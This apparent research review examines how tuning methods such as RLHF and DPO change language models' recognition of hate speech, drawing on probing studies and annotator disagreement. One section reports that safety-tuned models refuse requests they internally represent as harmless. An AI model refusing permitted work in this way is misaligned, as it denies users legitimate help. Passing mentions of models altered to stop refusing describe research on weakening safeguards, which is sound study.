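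These effects are still large compared with the effect of model size. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same training averaged 71.7, only 1.4 points more than the model an eighth of its size. GPT-5-mini, which did not have this training, averaged 55.3. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 29.4 even after training, largely because it often failed to answer in the required form.

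Full training made the model worse on versions of HateCheck in other languages. It was nearly perfect on harmless sentences but poor on slurs. The researchers suggest that it was more familiar with harmless text, but a higher threshold for flagging non-English text would produce the same pattern. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally did better on the multilingual HateCheck.

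### The mix of hateful and harmless examples

An older experiment shows that task data can also help a model that has already had RLHF. For *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) built about 52,000 training examples from posts in eight datasets. Each example combined a post and its label with an explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote, guided by human annotations, and the same post could appear with several explanations. They trained Llama-2-Chat on these examples and tested it on HateCheck, which was not in the training data. F1 rose by about 24% in relative terms for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

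Some of that gain may come from better-formatted answers, because Nghiem and Daumé replaced unusable ones with a random label. Even so, Meta's rounds of RLHF had left plenty of room for improvement. Much smaller models, including a version of Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, did not clearly benefit from the same data.

Before building the full dataset, Nghiem and Daumé tried different proportions of offensive and harmless examples. They used the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat and the same training method each time. These are the macro-F1 scores on validation data:

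| Offensive examples per harmless one | HateCheck | HateXplain | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879 | 0.534 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.533 | 0.473 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.495 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.574 | 0.528 | 0.408 |

Changing the mix from 1:1 to 4:1 cut the HateCheck score by 30 points, with the model's size, pretraining and number of RLHF rounds held constant.

The most likely explanation is that tuning lowered the model's threshold for calling text offensive. A model trained on four offensive posts for every harmless one learns that "offensive" is usually the right answer. The HateCheck validation set had equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences. If the model caught every hateful sentence, a score of 0.879 would mean a false-alarm rate of about 24%, and 0.574 would mean about 74%. Nghiem and Daumé don't report the actual rates, so the model may also have become worse at telling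 hateful sentences from harmless ones. HateXplain scores barely changed, perhaps because two of its three categories are offensive, so over-flagging lowers the score less.

### Training a model to apply a written policy

Nghiem and Daumé included a definition of each label in the prompts, so that the model could learn to apply a definition as well as recognise particular kinds of post. Developers of moderation models use the same idea. Meta's Llama Guard takes a conversation and a list of prohibited categories, and labels the conversation "safe" or "unsafe", listing any categories violated. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes a developer's own policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. A platform can change its rules by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier.

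Specialised training seems useful here because ordinary chat models follow definitions inconsistently. Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research, social media policies, official documents and chatbots. They broke these into 14 elements, such as the target, the possible consequences and any exceptions, then recombined them into new definitions of varying detail. More detailed definitions reduced misses in some cases and false alarms in others, but the effect differed between models and datasets.

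Llama Guard 3 was robust in the swear-word tests by Ye, Song and colleagues, which supports the case for training on the task. Those tests don't show whether the model would follow a changed policy.

A model trained this way may not use the policy. If every example from one dataset comes with the same definition, the model can use the definition to identify the dataset and apply the labels it learned for it. *From Specialization to Generalization* raises this problem and suggests paraphrasing the definitions during training. A stricter test would keep the posts the same and change the policy, for example by adding an exception for reclaimed slurs, then check whether only the relevant verdicts changed.

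All the HateCOT models also struggled to sort implicit hate speech into six unfamiliar types, such as irony and "white grievance", using the definitions in the prompt. They could apply a definition of hate speech to new posts, but they couldn't reliably make finer distinctions.

### Preference training on hate speech labels

Preference training usually rewards good replies, but developers can design the comparisons to reward correct labels instead. Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025) did this with DPO in *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*. They used about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, each containing a word that can be hateful. Three annotators had judged whether the word was hateful in each sentence.

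For each sentence, the preferred response stated the majority's verdict and the rejected response stated the opposite. The two were otherwise identical. DPO trains on such a pair with

loss = −log σ(β × [change(preferred) − change(rejected)])

where each change is how much the log-probability of a response has risen since the start of DPO, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The responses share every word before the label, so the shared parts cancel and leave

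loss = −log σ(β × change in log[P(correct label) / P(wrong label)])

This is very close to ordinary supervised training of a yes-or-no classifier. It uses a preference method, but what it teaches is the label.

Loftus and colleagues applied it to two versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, one with only supervised tuning and one with RLHF added afterwards. The recall, false-alarm rate, d′ and c in this table are approximate values calculated from the published F1 and accuracy.

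| Model | Macro-F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.760 | 78% | 26% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO on labels | 0.762 | 76% | 23% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Supervised and RLHF | 0.640 | 37% | 5% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Supervised and RLHF, then DPO on labels | 0.689 | 47% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

DPO on the labels made almost no difference to the supervised model. It improved the RLHF model by about five points, mostly by making it more likely to answer "hateful", but the RLHF model still did worse than the supervised model had without DPO.

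The more important comparison is between the two starting models. The RLHF model's macro-F1 was 12 points lower than the supervised model's, and it caught less than half as many hateful uses. Nearly all of the difference comes from the threshold, although F1 alone would suggest that RLHF had damaged the model's ability to recognise hate speech. The published scores are averages over ten test runs and leave out invalid answers, so the RLHF model's d′ could be from about 1.3 to 1.5, which may be above or below the supervised model's 1.4.

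A second task allows a better check. Loftus and colleagues asked the models how many annotators would find a word hateful: all, most, half, few or none. They trained separate DPO versions on these answers. The answers form a scale, so the published counts also give an AUROC for separating the words that most annotators called hateful from the rest.

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.271 | 0.74 |
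| Supervised, then DPO on agreement | 0.240 | 0.69 |
| Supervised and RLHF | 0.308 | 0.76 |
| Supervised and RLHF, then DPO on agreement | 0.311 | 0.75 |

The RLHF model was slightly better than the supervised model on this measure, but the difference was too small to mean much. Together, the two tasks suggest that RLHF changed the model's threshold for answering "hateful" but had little effect on its ability to distinguish hateful uses from harmless ones.

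This result comes from only one pair of models on one narrow task, and the researchers compressed the models to save memory. They also used a plain instruction format, which may have suited one version better than the other. But the result doesn't support the idea that models recognise hate well because of RLHF.

Loftus and colleagues conclude that DPO helps the RLHF model predict agreement, but macro-F1 rose by only 0.003. The gain was also inconsistent across three reworded prompts, tested on a tenth of the data. They did not train a model on the same labels with ordinary supervised learning, so their results can't show that DPO is better than that method. In earlier work on the same dataset, a much smaller BERT-based classifier reached an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.763 for their best model.

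### What ordinary reward models prefer

How a reward model judges harm depends on the human preferences it was trained on. Meta tested several reward models on Anthropic's pairs of more and less harmful responses, where guessing would score 50%. Meta's own safety reward model, which had trained on data of this kind, agreed with the annotators on 74.7% of the pairs. SteamSHP-XL, which other researchers had trained to predict which answer people would find more helpful, agreed on only 34.2%, so it usually preferred the response that annotators had judged more harmful.

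Even reward models with broader training may give low scores to frank discussion of hate speech. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) studied this with 370,788 explanations of why a post was or wasn't offensive. Four language models each wrote three explanations for each of 30,899 posts. For the first, the model was given only the post. For the second, it was also told whether people had labelled the post offensive. For the third, it was also given the targeted group and a human-written description of the stereotype.

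They then scored the explanations with two open reward models, URM and ArmoRM, both built on eight-billion-parameter Llama models. They also asked people to rank the explanations for 200 sampled posts by how faithfully each explained its post. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each rated the explanation with more context higher.

| Comparison | URM | ArmoRM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
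| Label given, against post only | 58% | 62% | 56% |
| Stereotype given, against post only | 44% | 49% | 61% |
| Stereotype given, against label only | 23% | 28% | 55% |

The reward models scored explanations based on the label alone above those that spelled out the stereotype about three quarters of the time, while people slightly preferred the fuller explanations. Rewards also tended to be higher for explanations that automatic detectors rated inoffensive, and lower for those with negative sentiment. Vecchi and colleagues argue that safety training has led these models to reward sanitised language, even when an accurate explanation has to mention something offensive.

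The human evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The researchers discarded 257 of 600 annotations for poor quality, and people put the three explanations in the expected order for only 23% of posts, compared with 17% by chance. A reward model that matched these people perfectly would prefer the fullest explanation to the middle one only about 55% of the time. Vecchi and colleagues' new reward model did so 79% of the time, which fits the intended order better but probably overstates how much people prefer the fullest explanation.

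The first row of the table matters most for recognition. The second explanation differs from the first because its writer knew the correct label, and both reward models scored it higher about as often as people preferred it. They therefore gave some credit for a correct verdict, but they penalised detail about who the post attacked and how.

RLHF with such a reward model could teach a chat model to describe hate speech in vague, polite terms, while only weakly training it to classify hate speech more accurately. Vecchi and colleagues did not train a chat model this way, so the effect on its classifications is unknown. But their results count against the assumption that each additional round of general preference training necessarily teaches a model to recognise hate speech.

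## Does tuning change what the model represents or only what it answers?

Tuning probably changes how a model uses information about harm more than whether it has that information. Researchers can use a model's internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well in base models as in chat-tuned ones. If the same is true of hate speech, tuned models classify it more accurately mostly because tuning connects what the model already represents to the words "Yes" and "No". But few of these experiments used hate speech, and the methods can easily overstate how much information a model represents.

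### How a probe works

While a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and every layer updates that list. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers:

P(toxic) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, often averaged over all the tokens in the text. The weights w are a list of the same length as h, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, save the hidden states, and adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged. They then test the probe on new texts.

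The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and texts further along it get higher scores. Subtracting the average hidden state of harmless texts from that of toxic texts is a quicker way to find such a direction.

A probe can detect toxicity even when the model answers wrongly. The model chooses its next word by comparing its final hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each word, and it favours "Yes" over "No" only if the hidden state matches "Yes" better. The hidden state can contain information about toxicity that doesn't affect this comparison much. A probe also works on base models that don't answer in the required format.

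However, a probe learns from labels, and with a thousand or more weights it can pick up any cue that differs between the toxic and harmless examples, even one unrelated to how the model would judge them.

### What DPO did to GPT-2's toxic vectors

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used a probe to find the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic text, then checked what DPO did to them.

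The probe was a simple classifier trained on Jigsaw's collection of 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. It used GPT-2's last-layer hidden states, averaged over each comment, and classified about 94% of held-out comments correctly. GPT-2 had no instruction tuning or RLHF, so the information the probe used came from pretraining alone. The 94% is hard to compare with other results, though, because it is plain accuracy.

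Next they looked for weights that matched the probe. Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block that adds a sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state x:

output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Each vᵢ is a "value vector", and each layer has 4,096 of them. The corresponding "key vector", kᵢ, determines how strongly the current hidden state activates vᵢ, and f is a fixed function. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe and worked out which words each one made more likely. Several of the closest matches promoted swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

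To test whether these vectors affected what GPT-2 wrote, the researchers subtracted them from the last layer's hidden states while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text. Subtracting a single value vector lowered the average toxicity score from Perspective from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

The DPO training set contained 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Training on about 6,000 of these pairs was enough to reduce the toxicity score to 0.208. But the weights barely changed. Every set of weights in the model, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction.

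After DPO, the toxic vectors were still there but activated less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the hidden state away from the regions where the toxic key vectors respond. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed GPT-2's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

Some of the drop in activation may just reflect less toxic text, because activation was measured while each model generated 20 tokens of its own. However, the two models' hidden states also showed a consistent shift when compared on matching prompts.

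The experiment doesn't directly show that GPT-2 could still recognise toxic content after DPO. The toxic vectors promote toxic words in the model's output, which is different from judging someone else's comment, and the main results don't include a test of the probe after DPO. The weights hardly changed, so GPT-2 probably kept most of the information the probe relied on, but those small changes were enough to halve its toxic output.

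### A change spread across the whole network

The toxic vectors explain only a small part of what DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer base models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). Their probes classified more than 91% of test comments correctly in all four models.

They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. (A neuron here is one value vector and its key vector.) If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, the patched model's toxicity should have fallen nearly to the DPO model's level. The toxicity scores in this table come from Detoxify, an automatic classifier, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

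| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the rest wrote more. The reductions came from neurons that pointed towards toxicity becoming less active and neurons that pointed away from it becoming more active. The increases and reductions largely cancelled out, and the fall in toxicity was the net effect. Patching only the neurons that wrote less in the toxic direction reproduced most of the fall, or even more than all of it, as one would expect when the neurons that moved the other way are left out.

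Yang and colleagues corrected the explanation of how DPO works, but their results still fit the broader conclusion that it changes a model only slightly. In all four models, the value vectors after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before it. Both teams suggest that DPO's penalty for diverging from the original model keeps the changes small. RLHF with PPO usually has a similar penalty, so it might work in much the same way, but neither team tested it.

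### Do old probes still work after training?

A direct test is to fit a probe before tuning and use the same probe again afterwards. If the probe performs worse, fitting a new one can show whether the information is gone or has only moved to a different direction. Wehner and Fritz (2025) did this with the base version of Gemma 3 1B in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*.

The researchers had Gemma reply to toxic comments from news sites and used a text classifier to label each reply as toxic or not. They trained each probe to predict these labels from the hidden states at layer 20, averaged over the reply. They then had Gemma write five replies to each of 10,000 comments. For DPO, they used the least toxic of the five as the preferred response and the most toxic as the rejected one. They selected these pairs with the text classifier in one version, a single probe in another, and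 ten probes in a third.

Gemma wrote toxic replies 23% of the time before DPO. The AUROC figures below are for probes fitted before DPO that were not used to choose the pairs, and for new probes fitted after DPO.

| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies after DPO | AUROC, old probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
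| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

DPO with the text classifier reduced the old probes' accuracy the most. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining probes restores high accuracy, but in this case the new probes did even worse than the old ones. Their conclusion fits a separate experiment in which they fine-tuned Gemma on toxic comments and penalised it when a probe detected toxicity. Afterwards, the probe they had trained against had an AUROC of 0.942, while new probes scored 0.973. They infer that probes could still detect toxicity easily, but along a slightly different direction.

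The old probes lost so little in that second experiment because training lowered the scores for toxic and harmless text together. The texts' ranking stayed much the same, so a lower cut-off would restore most of the lost accuracy.

The AUROC of 0.770 after ordinary DPO has simpler explanations than DPO destroying some of Gemma's information about toxicity. Only 11% of the replies were toxic after DPO, so new probes had fewer toxic examples to learn from. The remaining toxic replies were probably also milder and harder to classify, because DPO had discouraged the obvious ones. The results are also noisy, because Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured the toxicity rate on 100 replies. If they tested the probes on the same replies, only about 11 were toxic, and the margin of error on the AUROC would be roughly ±0.17.

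Their explanation for why DPO with probes did better is also doubtful. They suggest that it pushes the model to preserve whatever the probes detect. But all three versions of DPO train the model only on pairs of texts, and the probes affect training only by helping to choose those pairs.

These probes read Gemma's hidden states while it wrote its own replies. A model that has learned to reply politely may still represent the toxicity of the comment it is replying to, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

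### Base and tuned models side by side

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that probes detected harmful intent about equally well in the hidden states of small base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The study covered four model families, and each probe needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. AUROC averaged 0.982 and differed by at most 0.013 between versions of the same model, including versions altered to stop refusing.

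Tuning sometimes changed the direction that represents harm in the model without removing the information. In three of the four families, the base model's direction worked almost as well on the tuned model. In Gemma 3, however, tuning rotated the direction by 73 degrees. When Llorente-Saguer used the base model's direction on the tuned Gemma, AUROC fell to 0.922, and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 18%, compared with 75% for the tuned model's own direction. A researcher who tested only the old probe would have concluded that tuning had badly damaged Gemma's representation of harm, but a new probe recovered an AUROC of about 0.98.

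*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes fitted on base models sometimes work on their instruction-tuned versions. It concludes that instruction tuning changes surface behaviour rather than the underlying representations. The Gemma result suggests this conclusion is too strong, because tuning can change a representation a lot while leaving the same distinctions in it.

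Comparing only the base and final models can't show which stage of tuning caused such a change. In the exploratory forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed 39 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. They calculated separate directions for seven kinds of harmful request, including hate speech. One of the sharpest changes came between the base model and the copy after supervised instruction tuning. The directions after instruction tuning, after DPO and in the final model were all very similar.

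If that result holds up, preference training did little to reorganise how Olmo represents harm. That would be evidence against giving RLHF the credit, although Olmo's preference training used DPO, which differs from the reward-model training behind GPT-3.5. The direction for hate speech also moved somewhat closer to the direction for harm in general during instruction tuning. But as the Gemma results show, a change in a direction doesn't mean the model has become better or worse at separating toxic from harmless text.

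*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) relates the toxicity of models' outputs to their internal representations, two things most studies measure separately, in more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models. However, the behaviour it examines is what the models write, not how they judge posts. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which Google retrained without notice, so scores from different dates may not be comparable (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

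### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If a chat model represented harm only as "something I should refuse", a probe for harm on a tuned model would be detecting the coming refusal instead.

They read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat template adds. They first located the typical hidden states for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. Then they looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

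When the model handled an instruction wrongly, its internal representation at the end of that instruction still tended to be close to those for other instructions of the same kind. A harmless instruction that the model went on to refuse was closer to the harmless group at this point. At the end of the whole prompt, the pattern reversed, and the same instruction was closer to the refused group. The model could therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which would explain some of the needless refusals that safety-tuned models produce.

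Zhao and colleagues then changed the model's hidden states directly, a technique called steering. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states for a harmless instruction made the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore added a question after the instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. To call a prompt harmful, the model now had to use a word that normally begins a helpful reply.

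Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This result is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's verdict. It also fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken refusals while harmful requests stay easy to identify internally.

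A large angle between the two directions would not have shown that they represent different concepts. Llorente-Saguer also found directions about 73 degrees apart by summarising the same tuned models' hidden states in two ways, using either the highest value of each number across the tokens or only the last token. Both directions separated harmful from harmless requests well, and they could represent two different concepts or two views of the same one.

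### Toxicity, topic or style?

A probe may score highly without detecting harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every request from the main harmful collection ended with a punctuation mark, and almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation would have scored an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed the punctuation before fitting any probes. He also tested the probes on XSTest's safe questions that look risky. The average AUROC was still at least 0.975, so the probes are unlikely to have relied only on alarming words.

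The Olmo experiment gives a stronger reason to be cautious about probe scores. Maruyama and Pace's probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even at the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing about language. The harmful and harmless requests used different words, and even a nearly random network gives different words different hidden states, so the probes could separate the requests by wording alone. When the researchers had a language model reword the test requests, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded requests rose unevenly over the rest of pretraining and were high again after tuning.

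The same problem could affect the toxicity probes in GPT-2 and the newer base models. The words most closely associated with those probes were mostly swear words, and a probe that detects swearing would classify many online comments correctly. But it might fail on HateCheck's harmless sentences that contain swearing and its hateful sentences that don't. Harmful requests aren't a good substitute either, since someone can politely ask how to build a weapon.

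Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used material much closer to hate speech. They wrote matched pairs of harmful and safe statements about the same subject, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Other pairs differed only by the word "not". A probe that detected only the topic could not distinguish the statements in a pair.

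Their probe also used no labels. The researchers added "Yes" or "No" to the end of each statement and fitted the probe by minimising

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the versions of a statement ending in "Yes" and "No". The first term makes the two outputs add up to 1, since a statement and its denial can't both be true. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Each statement's score is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and the test is whether safe and harmful statements get clearly different scores.

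As a check, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had represented the pairs consistently, which suggests that their representations depended on the meaning of "not" rather than just the presence of an extra word. Other models showed no similar drop.

Instruction-tuned models gave more stable results than base models, and larger models separated the statements more accurately. This is some evidence that tuning changes how models represent statements about groups. But the method was designed to find what a model represents as true, and stereotypes are usually false as well as harmful, so the probe may have detected falsehood instead of toxicity. Tuned models have also been trained on more statements followed by "Yes" or "No", so the answer format could still favour them.

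### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can detect toxicity from information that the model doesn't use when it gives a verdict. Llorente-Saguer raises this caution about his own results, since a probe finds a direction that separates the examples and the model may rely on a different feature. Subtracting the probe's direction made GPT-2 and the newer base models write less toxic text, but only the experiment by Zhao and colleagues tied a direction to a verdict. That experiment used harmful requests and chat-tuned models.

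This gap between having information and using it could explain why two earlier findings seem to conflict. Azmat and colleagues found that tuning raised the AUROC of models' yes-or-no answers, while probes often show little difference between base and tuned models. Both can be right if base models represent harm but don't reliably connect it to the answer. Tuning would then make a model much better at recognising harm when prompted, without adding much to the information it represents about harm. The RLHF model that Loftus and colleagues tested also fits this account, since it mainly became less likely to answer "hateful".

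The probe results don't rule out that tuning improves what the model represents. Base and tuned models both score about 0.98 on an easy test, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Harder material might reveal one, especially reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and hatred without offensive words. Pretraining can also affect how well a model represents toxicity before tuning. In the Olmo models, toxicity probes became slightly more accurate when the pretraining data included more 4chan text.

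For someone building a moderation system, how they plan to extract the information matters more than where it came from. A team that only prompts a model benefits from tuning, because it sees just the answers. A team with labelled posts and access to the weights can train its own classifier on a base model, as Girón and colleagues did.

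## Whose standard of toxicity does a tuned model apply?

A tuned model applies its own standard, which a prompt can shift but does not fully replace. Tuned models also differ from one another, sometimes widely, on the same sentence. It is less clear how much of this comes from tuning. In the best comparison of base and tuned models, tuning made models worse at reproducing the spread of people's answers, but that comparison mostly covered opinions and preferences, not toxicity.

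Recall, false-alarm rates and AUROC all assume that each text has a correct label. For many posts, people disagree about what that label is.

### How several opinions become one label

For many toxicity datasets, researchers ask several people to label each post and keep the most common label. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, the dataset records "hateful", just as it would if all five had agreed. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out that definitions of hate speech vary between research projects, laws and platforms, so annotators often rely on their own understanding of the term.

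Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared these highlights for posts on the border between the two labels. Of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73% highlighted substantially overlapping words, and there was no significant difference from pairs who chose the same label. These annotators apparently noticed the same evidence but, like models, had different thresholds, which may be one reason why models score so poorly on HateXplain. Training a classifier on the full spread of labels appropriately lowered its confidence on borderline posts, but did not make it more accurate on them.

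The majority also depends on who the annotators are. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses one dataset annotated by volunteers from an opt-in website, about two thirds of whom did not identify as men, and another annotated by a sample meant to represent the US population.

The group whose ratings a model appears to match best can change from one dataset to another. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), a GPT model's ratings of offensiveness correlated better with Black annotators' ratings than with Asian annotators' on one dataset, but the reverse was true on three others. The study covered only tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning moved them closer to any group.

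### Gaining accuracy while losing the disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, separate two tasks that a single accuracy score mixes up. Let p be the share of annotators who call a post hateful, and p̂ the model's estimate of that share. To predict the majority label, the model only needs p̂ to be on the same side of 0.5 as p. To predict the disagreement, it needs a small error,

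error = |p − p̂|

averaged over the posts. Ni and colleagues also check whether the model knows which posts divide people, by correlating p(1 − p) with p̂(1 − p̂). Both expressions are largest when opinion is evenly split.

Suppose 60% of annotators call one post hateful and 40% call another hateful. A model that estimates 45% for both gets one majority label right, and its estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average. A model that estimates 98% and 2% gets both majority labels right, but its estimates are off by 38 points on average and barely reflect the annotators' disagreement.

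Reinforcement learning could push a model in this direction. Imagine that a model answers "hateful" with probability q and earns a reward of 1 whenever it matches a randomly chosen annotator. Its expected reward is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If more than half of people would call a post hateful, a model rewarded for matching a person's label gets the highest expected reward by always answering "hateful", even if 49% disagree. The next-token loss used in pretraining is lowest when the model's probability of answering "hateful" equals the share of people who would, so pretraining favours reproducing the split. RLHF is less extreme in practice because it penalises moving too far from the starting model, and it rarely rewards toxicity labels directly.

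### Does tuning have this effect?

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of tests, many tasks showed the model some of a person's earlier answers and asked it to predict the next one. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary ability tests with a single right answer, tuning usually helped or made no difference.

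They also measured how closely each model's answer probabilities matched a target distribution, such as how people in a given country answered a survey question. The tuned version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons, with the one exception being Llama on a task about drawing coloured balls from an urn. On the survey questions, tuning raised Gemma's divergence from 0.094 to 0.270, where 0 is a perfect match.

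This evidence bears directly on tuning but only indirectly on toxicity, because none of the seven datasets in the second set of tests was about toxic text. The wider collection has more than 90 tasks, one of which uses people's ratings of how safe chatbot conversations are. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may concentrate a model's probability on the highest-reward answer, or that tuning may focus too much on questions with one right answer. They tested only the base and final models, so they can't tell which stage of tuning is responsible.

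In the closest test on hate speech, by contrast, Loftus and colleagues asked models how many annotators would find a word hateful, and their model with RLHF did slightly better than the one with only supervised tuning. The two results may be compatible, because a model can put nearly all its probability on one answer and still predict, when asked, that people will disagree. Ni and colleagues found that asking a model to estimate how annotators would split predicted disagreement much better than sampling its verdict ten times and counting the answers.

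They also tested whether training on reasoning helps, by comparing RLHF models of 8 to 671 billion parameters with counterparts from the DeepSeek-R1 series. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and trained the smaller models in the series to imitate R1's reasoning. On the most disputed items across hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses, the reasoning models had a smaller error than the RLHF models in only 18% of comparisons.

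The results for hate speech alone are more mixed. These are averages over the five model sizes on the Gab Hate Corpus, with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Majority-label F1, random posts | Correlation with human disagreement, random posts | Error, random posts | Error, disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.294 | 0.362 | 0.229 | 0.233 |
| RLHF, step-by-step reasoning | 0.373 | 0.363 | 0.203 | 0.207 |
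| Reasoning-trained | 0.394 | 0.374 | 0.177 | 0.222 |

On random posts, the reasoning models were the best of the three at predicting both the majority label and the disagreement. On disputed posts, they did slightly better than RLHF models that answered directly and slightly worse than those that reasoned step by step.

None of the language models did well on the disputed posts. Between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view on these posts, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.167, while the best language model had an average error of 0.170. On random posts, DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on human ratings, had an error of only 0.115.

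Larger models outperformed smaller ones more reliably at predicting the majority label than at predicting how labels split on disputed items. But Ni and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results compare two kinds of tuning and don't show what RLHF itself does.

An experiment could also vary whose preferences a model learns. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes models trained with DPO on toxicity ratings from separate demographic groups, and five ways of handling disagreement between raters. However, it measures the toxicity of what the models wrote. Asking the same models to judge posts would show whether they had also adopted their raters' standards.

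### The definition a model uses by default

If a prompt doesn't define toxicity, a model judging whether a text is toxic has to rely on a meaning it picked up in training. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine tuned models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar each explanation was to the official definitions of six toxicity datasets.

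Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to classify its texts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Signs that a model had memorised the texts were not positively correlated with accuracy. Some models may therefore seem better at recognising toxicity partly because their definition is closer to the researchers'. This evidence is only correlational, and a more capable model might both write better explanations and classify better.

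Casanova and colleagues found that giving models a definition to apply, labelled examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' original mistakes. Mistakes made with high confidence were especially persistent. They measured mistakes against each dataset's labels, so some may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

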